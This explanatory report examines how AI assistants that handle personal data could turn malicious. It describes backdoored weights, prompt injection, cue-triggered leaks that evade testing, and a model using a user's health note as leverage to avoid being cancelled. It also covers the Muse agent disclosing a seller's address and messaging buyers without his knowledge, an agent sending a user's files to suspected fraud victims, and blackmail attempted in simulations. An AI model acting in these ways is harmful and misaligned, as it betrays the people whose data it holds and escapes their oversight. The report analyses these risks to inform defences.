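# Malicious AI models with access to personal data: attack routes, harms and trust in deployed systems

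## How AI systems come to hold personal data

An artificial intelligence (AI) assistant is a computer system that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to requests made in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many of these requests involve personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including what others can infer about them. Someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord has to give their address and describe the problem. An assistant that can open an inbox takes in far more information, both about its user and about everyone who has written to them. A malicious model inside the assistant could abuse that access.

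ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December, up from more than 900 million in February, according to OpenAI figures reported by Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Assistants that act inside a person's accounts are newer and have fewer users. Meta launched one, Muse, on 8 September 2026. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put its American downloads at more than 10 million within 40 days, but only 30% of American users stayed beyond a week, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Muse had 3 million weekly users at the start of October, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*. OpenAI released its own version, a family of assistants called "dots", in late September. On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT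 Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

### Models and weights

An assistant's model produces its answers. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a model as a set of numerical weights in an interconnected structure. The first layer of weights transforms the user's text, and each later layer transforms the result of the one before it, until the last layer produces the output.

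Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, which often start out random, step by step until its outputs fit the training data more closely. For a large language model, the kind inside a chatbot, the first stage is pre-training on an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, in which the model learns to predict the next word. After "four score and seven", for instance, the most likely next word is "years". A model at this stage is not much use, so developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as example conversations for a chatbot.

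Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. When an assistant appears to know its user, it is usually because the surrounding software has included text about her in the model's input along with her request.

People can use a model in two ways. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and customers use it through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to it. They never see the weights. A downloadable model, often called an open-weight model, has published weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and fine-tune it. Examples include DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, all from Chinese developers. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning is relatively cheap and the smallest models run on a laptop. A hospital or bank that wants its own assistant will therefore almost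 always build on a model someone else trained.

Whether a model is hosted or downloaded determines who receives the data. Everything a person sends to a hosted model goes to the model provider, and the person has no real way to check what happens to it afterwards. With a downloaded model, the data can stay on machines controlled by the deployer, the organisation or person that puts the model into use and decides what data it can reach. This keeps the data from the model provider but not from the deployer.

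### Tools, agents and memory

A model on its own only produces output. It becomes part of an agent when developers surround it with software that can act on that output, which Rescorla calls an agent wrapper. The wrapper gives the model access to tools, which are functions such as reading email, searching the web or sending a message. To use a tool, the model produces specially structured text that names it. The wrapper detects this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Each tool comes with a written description, so developers can add another without retraining the model.

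In retrieval, the software fetches documents relevant to a request, from the web or a company's files, and adds their text to the model's input. Memory is information about a user that the system keeps between conversations and later gives back to the model.

The newest assistants combine all of this and run continuously. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each of OpenAI's dots, which are AI agents, works on a separate computer in the cloud, where it has a browser, and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, writes that dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus subscribers in the United States can approve purchases inside ChatGPT.

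### Where personal data enters

Personal data reaches AI systems at six main points. The table gives an example of each and lists who can normally see the data there. The entries are for a hosted model unless marked otherwise.

| Point of entry | Example | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|
| What users type or upload | A question about a rash, with a photograph | The model provider and its contractors; on a business account, the employer's administrators |
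| Memory | A saved note that the user is pregnant | The same people, for as long as the note exists |
| Connected accounts | An inbox, a calendar, a phone's address book | The company that runs the account, and now also the assistant's provider |
| Retrieved documents | A personnel file in a company's document store | The deployer, and the model provider once the text enters the model's input |
| Fine-tuning data | Past customer records or support chats | Whoever prepares the dataset; possibly later users, if the model reproduces parts of it |
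| Provider logs | Whole conversations, with times, device and rough location | The provider's staff and contractors; courts and authorities with a lawful demand |

People have typed sensitive information into online services for decades, but the services often had no need to process it. Rescorla compares a chatbot with a video call to a doctor. The video company carries a conversation between two humans and doesn't need its content, whereas a chatbot has direct access to everything the patient tells it and frequently stores it indefinitely. He also gives the example of banks, which commonly email customers that a statement is ready and make them log in to read it, so the email provider never receives the statement. An agent that helps with the customer's finances needs the statement itself.

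Connecting an account can transfer years of records at once. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the full transaction history within seconds, and that withdrawing permission later does not recover what it has already seen. In the same source, Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out that this also affects people who never signed up, because an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what her friends and family sent her. If a user connects her contacts to OpenAI, the company uploads them and checks which of those people have accounts, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

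Users and companies sometimes disagree about what data an AI system has been given permission to access. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta replied that the feature is opt-in and requires the user to enable two separate settings. Aten maintains that he did not give the agent those permissions.

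Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to notice. *Identifying Privacy Risks*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, gives the example of a firm that collects customer records to process transactions and later reuses them to train a model. Large models often memorise exact examples from their training data, so a detail from one customer's file could appear in an answer to someone else. Conversations with an assistant can also become training data. OpenAI, for example, may train its models on what individual customers type unless they opt out.

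Chat logs can remain after a conversation ends. OpenAI commits to removing a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security, fraud and legal duties. It may also keep material that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. The legal exception can be broad. Rescorla cites a court order that required OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with *The New York Times*. Business customers have separate agreements, and some can set the retention period themselves, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Employees or patients whose details pass through these customers' systems have no say in that period.

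### The parties

Whether all this data is safe depends on the conduct of several parties, many of whom have no dealings with one another. Rescorla's list, adapted slightly, has five:

- the model provider, which trains the model and supplies it as a hosted service or as downloadable weights
- the deployer, which may be the same company, a business customer, or a person running a downloaded model at home
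- the tool supplier, which runs a service that the agent calls, such as a search engine or a mail system
- the training-data source, whose web pages, books or records went into the model, often without the source's knowledge
- the outside author, who wrote an email, document or web page that the model later reads.

Misconduct by any one of them can make the whole system misbehave. The list does not include the person the data describes, who may have no relationship with anyone on it.

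Rescorla illustrates this with software that records a patient's conversation with her doctor and adds a transcript to her electronic health record. He counts five parties even in this simple case: the patient, the health care provider, the transcription company, the model provider and the company that runs the records system. The patient may have chosen her doctor, but she did not choose the three companies, and the transcription company's customer is the doctor or the practice. If a careful transcription company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the model provider receives nothing. But little changes for the patient, because the transcription company still holds the recording and the records company still holds the transcript.

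### One request, step by step

In an invented example, Ruth uses an assistant that can read her email, her calendar and the health notes on her phone. It can also search the web and send messages. The company that sells the assistant trained the model and hosts it, so the company is both model provider and deployer. Ruth types, "The clinic needs to move my scan. Find a time that works, and ask my sister to drive me."

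1. The wrapper assembles the model's first input. It contains the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, some saved memories (including the name of Ruth's sister, Hanna) and the request. All of it reaches the model as a single stream of text, with markers between the parts.

2. The model outputs a call to the email tool, with the clinic's name as the search term. The wrapper runs the search and returns the clinic's latest message, which offers Friday at nine or Tuesday at two. The message also gives Ruth's date of birth and patient number, and advises patients who take metformin, a diabetes drug, to check whether they should pause it before the scan. Several older messages from the clinic come back with it.

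3. The model outputs a call to the calendar tool for those two days. Friday morning is free. On Tuesday afternoon Ruth is meeting an employment lawyer. The model needed to know only that she was busy, and a narrower tool would have returned only that.

4. A call to the health notes follows, to find out whether Ruth takes metformin. She does. The same file mentions a period of depression some years ago.

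5. The model outputs a web search that combines the type of scan with the name of the drug. The query goes to a search company, and the text of several pages, all by people Ruth has never met, joins the model's input.

6. The model outputs two calls to the messaging tool. One accepts the Friday appointment, and the other asks Hanna for a lift.

7. With nothing left to look up, the model produces an ordinary reply. The wrapper shows it to Ruth: the scan is on Friday at nine, Hanna has a message, and Ruth should ask the clinic about her metformin. The system may also save the new appointment to memory.

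Ruth typed only two sentences, but by the end the model's input contained her diagnosis, her psychiatric history, the meeting with the lawyer and her patient number, along with text written by the clinic and by strangers on the web. She may not have seen any of the steps in between, because a wrapper can run tools without notifying the user.

The model could affect things outside the conversation only through its tools. It received data from email, calendar and health notes. The messaging tool sent text out, and so did the search tool, because whatever the model wrote in a query went to another company.

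Whether Ruth sees a message before it is sent depends on the product and the permissions she has granted. Keverenge reports that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Permissions can remove that step. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. According to Grantham-Philips, the agent agreed to a sale on its own, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew nothing about it. He later concluded that the agent had been able to disclose his address because of the "always allow" permissions he had granted at the start, and said he had expected it to check with him anyway.

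## What makes a model malicious

A malicious model is one that uses its access against its users or other people whose data it handles, whether by design, through tampering or in pursuit of its own goals. These other people include Ruth's sister Hanna, who never chose the assistant but whose messages it reads. The definition applies to a deployed model together with its standing instructions and the software around it, because the same weights can behave well in one product and badly in another.

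Calling a model malicious does not assume that it hates anyone or has intentions like a person's. When a company designs a harmful system, the intention is the company's. A model's own "goal" here means only a pattern in behaviour in which its outputs keep moving towards one result, by another route if one is blocked. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense. An observer can test for the pattern by changing the circumstances and checking whether the result stays the same, without deciding whether the model wants anything.

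### Five causes of one disclosure

Ruth was due to meet an employment lawyer in the week of her scan. Suppose that her employer now receives an email from her assistant with the note about her past depression attached. The email alone would not reveal the cause. There are at least five possibilities:

- A system designed to harm. The company that sells the assistant also sells health information to employers, and built the assistant to collect it.
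- Altered weights. The company is honest, but someone tampered with the model's training so that it forwards health records whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. Hidden behaviour of this kind is a backdoor.
- A hijacked model. The weights are sound, but a colleague's email contained an instruction, in invisible type, to send the notes to the personnel office, and the model treated it as Ruth's own. This is prompt injection.
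- Ends of its own. Nobody tampered with anything, but training left the model with a tendency to keep itself in use. Ruth had written that she would cancel the service, and the model used the note to put pressure on her.
- An error. Ruth asked the assistant to send in a sick note, and it attached the wrong file.

| Cause | Where the fault lies | Who could have prevented it | Whether it will recur |
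|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to harm | The company that built or deployed the system | That company, or an authority with the power to stop it | Yes, for as long as the company gains from it |
| Altered weights | Whoever tampered with the training or the weights | The model provider, by guarding both; the deployer, by choosing its supplier carefully | Yes, in every copy, whenever the trigger appears |
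| Hijacked model | The author of the hostile text | Mainly the deployer, by limiting what the model can send and to whom | Only if the model reads such text again, but anyone who can write to the user can try |
| Ends of its own | The training, and so the model provider, though nobody wanted the result | The provider, by training and testing; the deployer, by limiting access | Yes, when a similar situation comes up |
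| Error | The provider or the deployer, sometimes with a share for the user's settings | Both companies, by testing and by asking before sensitive steps | At some rate, which repairs can lower |

The definition covers systems designed to harm, models with altered weights and models with goals of their own. It excludes a model hijacked by text in its input, because the malice comes from whoever wrote the text and the model behaves normally again once the text is removed. A hijacked model can still do just as much damage during the task.

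Rescorla instead calls a problem safety when no party is malicious and security when at least one is, though he admits that the line can blur. This puts a model with goals of its own in the same category as a model that attaches the wrong file, since no person meant harm in either case. He groups them because he considers a harmful tool call the same problem as a harmful answer, wrong output that in this case goes to a tool. His example is an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety.

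The distinction between malice and error matters for personal data because it affects who receives the data. Files attached by mistake go to many different recipients, most of whom have no use for them, whereas a model pursuing a goal will send the file to whoever can do the most with it.

### The keyboard sale in Toronto

In September 2026 Meta's agent Muse disclosed the home address of Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, which looked much worse than attaching the wrong file. Meta had advertised at launch that Muse could negotiate on users' behalf, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Robb had given Muse "always allow" permissions for his keyboard listing on Facebook Marketplace. He had also put his pickup address in a template for its replies to buyers, Grantham-Philips reports.

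Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Guardian*, describes how a buyer named Usman asked on a Saturday whether a keyboard was still available. The account immediately replied that it was, and after they agreed on a price, Usman received the address. Some hours later he went with his wife and daughter to collect the keyboard and wrote from outside the building that he was there. The account replied "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later he received an apology for having "got tied up and missed you completely".

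Robb had written none of these messages. He didn't know that Usman existed, let alone that he was standing outside, and Usman thought throughout that he was dealing with Robb. Robb didn't write a message himself until 24 hours later, when he explained that Muse had taken over his Marketplace account.

Robb told *The Guardian* that he had entered the address as a pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to potential buyers. He also said Muse accepted low offers without asking him, and that he received no notice of the sale or the meeting. Techlicious wrote that Muse users get a notification before anything sensitive happens.

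The case for calling this an error is strong, even though a human seller who sent those last two messages would have been lying and Robb said that the agent was "almost like teasing the guy". Nobody gained. Usman wasted a trip, Robb had a stranger at his door and Meta had a scandal. Each message is also what a seller would typically write at that point in a sale. When a buyer says he has arrived, the seller usually replies that he is there too, and nothing in the reports suggests that Muse knew where Robb was. The address was in the template. On another of Robb's items, Muse appeared to tell a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that pricing error and made no further comment. The mistakes lack the common beneficiary one would expect if a company or the model itself had been pursuing a goal.

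Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent." A model produces text about its own past conduct in the same way as it produces any other text, so this sentence may accurately describe what happened without being evidence of why it happened.

Most of the fault lies with Meta, because the permission allowed far more than Robb understood when he granted it. Asking him before the address went out would have prevented the mistake. Another user with the same settings and a similar template would be exposed to the same mistake.

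Muse has continued to make errors with personal data, some affecting Meta's own staff. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts in which employees described messages about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed. One man's Muse usually sent him tide and weather information for fishing. In November it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Colleagues worried that the agent was mixing up conversations between user accounts. Muse had also supplied made-up information about purchases, so it may have invented the balances. Either would be an error, but only a mix-up between user accounts would have exposed a real person's finances.

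### Hard cases

A deployer can make an ordinary model malicious by adding a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that directs it to coax users into revealing their addresses and medical histories. Researchers have tested such chatbots on volunteers. The deployed model is malicious by design, and the deployer is at fault. Testing the weights alone would find nothing, because they are unchanged and may also be running honest chatbots elsewhere. The model provider can look for hostile instructions if it hosts the model, but it cannot see how people use weights they have downloaded.

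*Changed behaviour for selected users.* The provider of a hosted model controls everything between a request and its answer. Rescorla points out that it can change the model's behaviour at will, including for particular users. It can also detect certain requests and handle them separately, leaving the model's general quality intact, or write harmful responses itself without using the model. If a user has connected her accounts, a hostile provider can act as her, using her passwords and credit card.

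Such a provider could give a journalist an assistant that works normally but also copies out the names of her sources. A reviewer who tested the same product from another account would get the unaltered version. Downloading the weights removes this danger because the provider can no longer switch the model for one person. However, the customer still can't tell from reading the weights what the provider trained into them.

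Companies can treat users differently without malice, for example by trying out new versions on a fraction of their customers or applying stricter rules to children. Different treatment becomes malicious when a provider uses its access against the people it has singled out. Rescorla's known examples of slanted tuning are cruder and affected users generally: xAI's chatbot Grok at one point praised Elon Musk effusively, and some Chinese models refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

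A provider can also misuse conversations without altering the model. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If the allegation is true, OpenAI is at fault, and even a perfectly behaved model would not have prevented the misuse.

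*Tuning for engagement.* Many social networks choose what to show people based on what keeps them on the site. A chatbot can go further, because it writes for one person and talks to them directly. If its memory of a user suggests that she is loneliest late in the evening, it might message her then. Rescorla finds it hard to say whether such a system is malicious, since a company may not intend to harm its users but still choose to ignore evidence that it is harming them.

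The fairest test of malice seems to be what the provider knows. If it tunes a model for engagement with no reason to expect harm, it has made an error. But if it has good evidence that the tuning hurts some users, and still uses what they have confided to keep them talking, the system belongs with those designed to harm. Outsiders rarely see what a company knew or when, so a service can be malicious by this test for years before anyone can show it.

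A court may also order a provider to hand over conversations. The order that Rescorla mentions arose from copyright suits against OpenAI by *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the history. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT logs, out of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed. In October it proposed instead to search those 20 million and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, which it said would protect users better.

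On 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could matter, because OpenAI's fair use defence might depend on them. She considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order governing the parties' use of the material.

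On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps. Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had given their data to the company voluntarily, and that nobody questioned its right to keep the logs. He also found no rule requiring the court to choose the least burdensome method.

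The dispute over the logs continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and of concealing its search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов (2026) writes in a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, that OpenAI had allegedly built its own collection of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the *Times* sued, and that the sample it delivered in December 2025 was allegedly so heavily redacted that it was unusable. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling at the start of November.

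ChatGPT was not malicious in this case. The model played no part in the disclosure, and OpenAI opposed it. Users still lost some privacy, and OpenAI could have prevented this only by keeping fewer logs.

Suppose an agent sorting a user's files finds signs that he is defrauding people, and sends the files to the victims to warn them. Under the definition, the agent is malicious towards its user because it used the access he gave it against him, for a purpose nobody had set, even though many people would approve. "Malicious" here describes whom the agent acted against and leaves open whether it was justified.

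If the agent read the files correctly, it served the fraud's victims, who are also people the files describe. But if it mistook a legitimate business for a fraud, it sent an innocent man's accounts to his customers before anyone could correct it. A deployer who wants fraud reported can provide a way to report it to a human, and an agent that reports it that way is doing its job.

### Access granted and access taken

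A user grants a model access when she connects an account or agrees to a permission, knowing roughly what it covers. The model takes access if it reaches data in a way that nobody with the authority to do so has allowed, for instance by using a password it found in a file.

Much of the trouble with Muse falls between the two. Reuters describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, a messaging service that encrypts messages from sender to recipient. She was sure that she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had surprised him in a similar way, and that he had traced this to its default permission to read push notifications on Android phones. Signal's encryption does not protect notifications, because the phone has already decrypted the message to display it, so Muse could read the message without bypassing any security.

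The columnist Jason Aten and Meta have a similar disagreement about his Mac. Grantham-Philips reports that on 2 October Apple announced new controls for its Mac operating system because agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Apple did not name any company. Montana's attorney general has since opened a multistate investigation of Meta's Muse AI and given the company 30 days to respond, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

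If an assistant uses a password that nobody gave it, its deployer has reason to shut it down before finding out what it did with the data. But a malicious model inside an assistant with broad access has little need to break into anything, and using access it was granted gives no such warning. Ruth let her assistant read her health notes and send messages, so a log of it leaking the notes to her employer would contain the same two kinds of tool call as a log of ordinary work.

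### The argument that malice is irrelevant

Some would say that the distinction between malice and error makes no difference to the person harmed. Once Ruth's employer has read about her depression, she needs the same help and has much the same claim to compensation whether a criminal arranged the leak or the model picked the wrong file. Motive is also hard to establish in people, and harder in a set of weights. The most obvious precaution, giving the model less data and fewer ways to send it, works against every cause in the table. On this view, a deployer should count and reduce leaks without trying to establish whether they were malicious.

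This correctly describes what Ruth is owed, but it fails to predict what a model will do next, because counting leaks works only if future leaks resemble past ones.

If a tester runs *n* tasks typical of real use and sees no leak, the true leak rate *p* is probably low, provided that leaks are random and independent. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tasks, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the model leaks less than once in a thousand tasks. But if the model leaks only when a certain cue appears, and the tests don't include that cue, all 3,000 tasks will be clean even if the model leaks every time the cue appears in use. Rescorla thinks a provider might be able to build a model that performs normally under test and maliciously in production, and that this becomes easier if the model needs outside resources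 for its work, since those can carry the cue.

Malicious errors also differ from accidental ones in their timing. An assistant that accidentally misdirects one message in a thousand will mostly misdirect trivial ones, such as a lunch order or a dentist's reminder. Its expected harm per message is the error rate multiplied by the harm of misdirecting an average message. A malicious model could have an excellent error rate, misdirecting only one message in a year, and still do serious harm by sending a user's psychiatric history to their employer two days before a hearing.

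Defences are also somewhat less effective against an adversary. If two filters each miss one accidental leak in a hundred, and their misses are independent, only about one leak in ten thousand gets past both. Someone who wants the data out will look for a single phrasing that both filters miss and use it every time. Adversaries do adapt to defences. Rescorla cites a report by Anthropic that Chinese laboratories queried its models in bulk to train their own, hid the source of the queries behind proxy networks and mixed in innocuous queries so that the traffic would look normal. Those laboratories were outsiders exploiting a model, but a hostile provider or an attacker who has tampered with weights has the same incentive to study the defences.

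Average error rates are a fair guide only while nobody is exploiting the errors. Anyone who read about Robb's keyboard learned that they might get a seller's home address by making an offer on Marketplace. Usman wanted a keyboard, but a burglar or a violent former partner could have sent the same messages and received the same reply.

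## Harms to the people whose data a model holds

Meta's agent gave Matt Robb's address to a stranger. A malicious model could do the same, but it could also harm people without revealing anything. Harm here means damage that a model's use of personal data does to a person's interests, such as their money, health, safety, reputation or freedom to make up their own mind. There are four kinds of harm, and Ruth's assistant could cause all of them.

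| Kind of harm | What it could look like for Ruth | Must her data leave the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to others | The assistant sends her psychiatric history to her employer | Yes |
| Use of the data against her (fraud, coercion, manipulation) | It tells her that the clinic wants a deposit to hold Friday's scan, and gives a fraudster's account number | No |
| False or slanted advice fitted to what the model knows | It has read that she is short of money, and tells her to accept a poor settlement from her employer | No |
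| Actions taken with her credentials | It cancels her meeting with the lawyer from her own email account | No |

A company can check for leaks by scanning outgoing text for personal data such as patient numbers and diagnoses. This would catch the first harm in the table but miss the other three, because Ruth is entitled to see everything the assistant tells her and the lawyer's office already knows about the meeting. An assistant could therefore pass a leak test while defrauding its user, misleading her and acting in her name.

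The kinds can combine. Blackmail, which models have attempted in simulations, uses the threat of disclosure to get something else.

### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A model can also infer facts that aren't stated in any of the files it reads. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an everyday post that mentions traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The person who wrote the post also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. The vocabulary suggests that the person is in the Gulf, and the Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. A student aged 12 to 17 in 2010 would now be about 28 to 33.

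Language models are good at inferring personal details from text because learning to predict the next word also teaches them which words go with which places, ages and occupations. Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. If the clues are independent, the odds that a writer lives in Doha are the starting odds multiplied by a ratio for each clue, which is how much more often people in Doha write such a thing than other people do. Suppose that one writer in 10,000 lives there, and that four clues are each 20 times as common among them. The odds rise to about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Deleting one clue would lower this to 44%, still thousands of times the starting figure. Real clues overlap, and a model does not do this calculation explicitly, but the example shows why a text can still reveal a lot about its writer after names are removed.

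In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses by F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true cases the model found, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5% of a person's history.

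The model's errors followed stereotypes. It took technical subjects as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American, so it mistook half the women for men and about half the Pakistani users for people from other countries. It correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. A wrong inference can do as much damage as a right one if someone acts on it, and the person harmed is unlikely to find out why.

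Two other results are more dramatic but need careful interpretation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation, the most extreme case. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports accuracy above 80% for attributes inferred from Twitter accounts. For the public figures in that test, GPT-4 judged the results by comparing each inferred profile with the information it already had about the named person.

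Memory can turn an inference into a lasting record. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 conversations from the same volunteers and found health information in 21% of them. ChatGPT created more than 95% of its memory entries after messages that did not ask it to remember anything. It also tended to record passing symptoms as permanent diagnoses. If Ruth mentions one week that she is sleeping badly, a future model might read that she has insomnia.

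### Identifying anonymous people

A model can combine inferred details to identify an anonymous person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 87. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

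In a second experiment, the researchers matched forum accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. One model extracted details from the posts, a search found the most similar profiles, and another model compared the top candidates and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, this method found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that did not use language models. When the task was to link Reddit users across film communities, the method found only 2.8% of them, again with 99% of matches correct.

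The forum users had made their identities public, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The researchers had the agent try to identify 33 of the scientists. It appeared to identify 9, although the researchers could not confirm the matches with certainty.

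An assistant usually knows its user's name already, so identification matters more for people the user mentions without naming, and for redacted conversations that companies release or hand over, such as the 20 million ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case. Removing identifying details from such logs probably protects people less than it used to.

### Personal data and persuasion

A model that knows a lot about someone might be better at persuading them. Two prominent studies seemed to conflict on this until one was corrected.

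Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for short structured debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 21.9%, which could easily have been chance. Human debaters did not measurably benefit from having the facts.

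Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data shows what the data contributed. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a calculation error and gives the correct P value as 0.07. The estimated gain is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The study still shows that GPT-4 with personal data outperformed human debaters, but it no longer establishes that the data was the reason.

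Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made the same comparison on a far larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement on political issues from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them. The researchers personalised the models by adding the participant's opinion and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on personalised conversations, or training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

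The main difference between the two studies is that Salvi's headline result compares a model with a human, while Hackenburg's compares models with and without personal data. Salvi and colleagues also had only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, too few to detect a small effect reliably. They measured the odds of a higher answer on a five-point scale after people had argued for an assigned side in a debate, so their 81.2% and Hackenburg's 0.43 points are estimates of different quantities. The corrected interval is easily compatible with an effect as small as Hackenburg's, and Hackenburg's result is the better guide to how much a few personal facts add to the persuasiveness of a political argument.

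Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage in having GPT-4 tailor messages to their readers, even when it used more of the readers' attributes. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones.

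A real assistant has far more than six facts about its user, and months in which to use them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to this situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant and gave it to 3,160 American voters, many of whom brought over a summary of their preferences from an assistant they already used. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed some copies to argue covertly against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

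The covert assistant was limited mainly by a lack of opportunity, since 40% of the people with it never saw it mention the policy. A side experiment removed that obstacle by paying participants to discuss social media. The assistant gave some of them a balanced account and others a favourable one. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

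People ask models for advice, so a malicious model could influence Ruth's employment claim through slanted advice without having to steer the conversation towards it. Rescorla writes that a search engine usually sends people to other sources while a chatbot answers directly, so users may be more likely to treat the chatbot's answer as authoritative.

Trust may also grow with use, whether or not the model is personalised. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long questionnaire, and some had neither. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and considered it more competent. Personalisation made no difference to either. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of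 its plausible suggestions, and their disclosures increased faster, but these findings were small and exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

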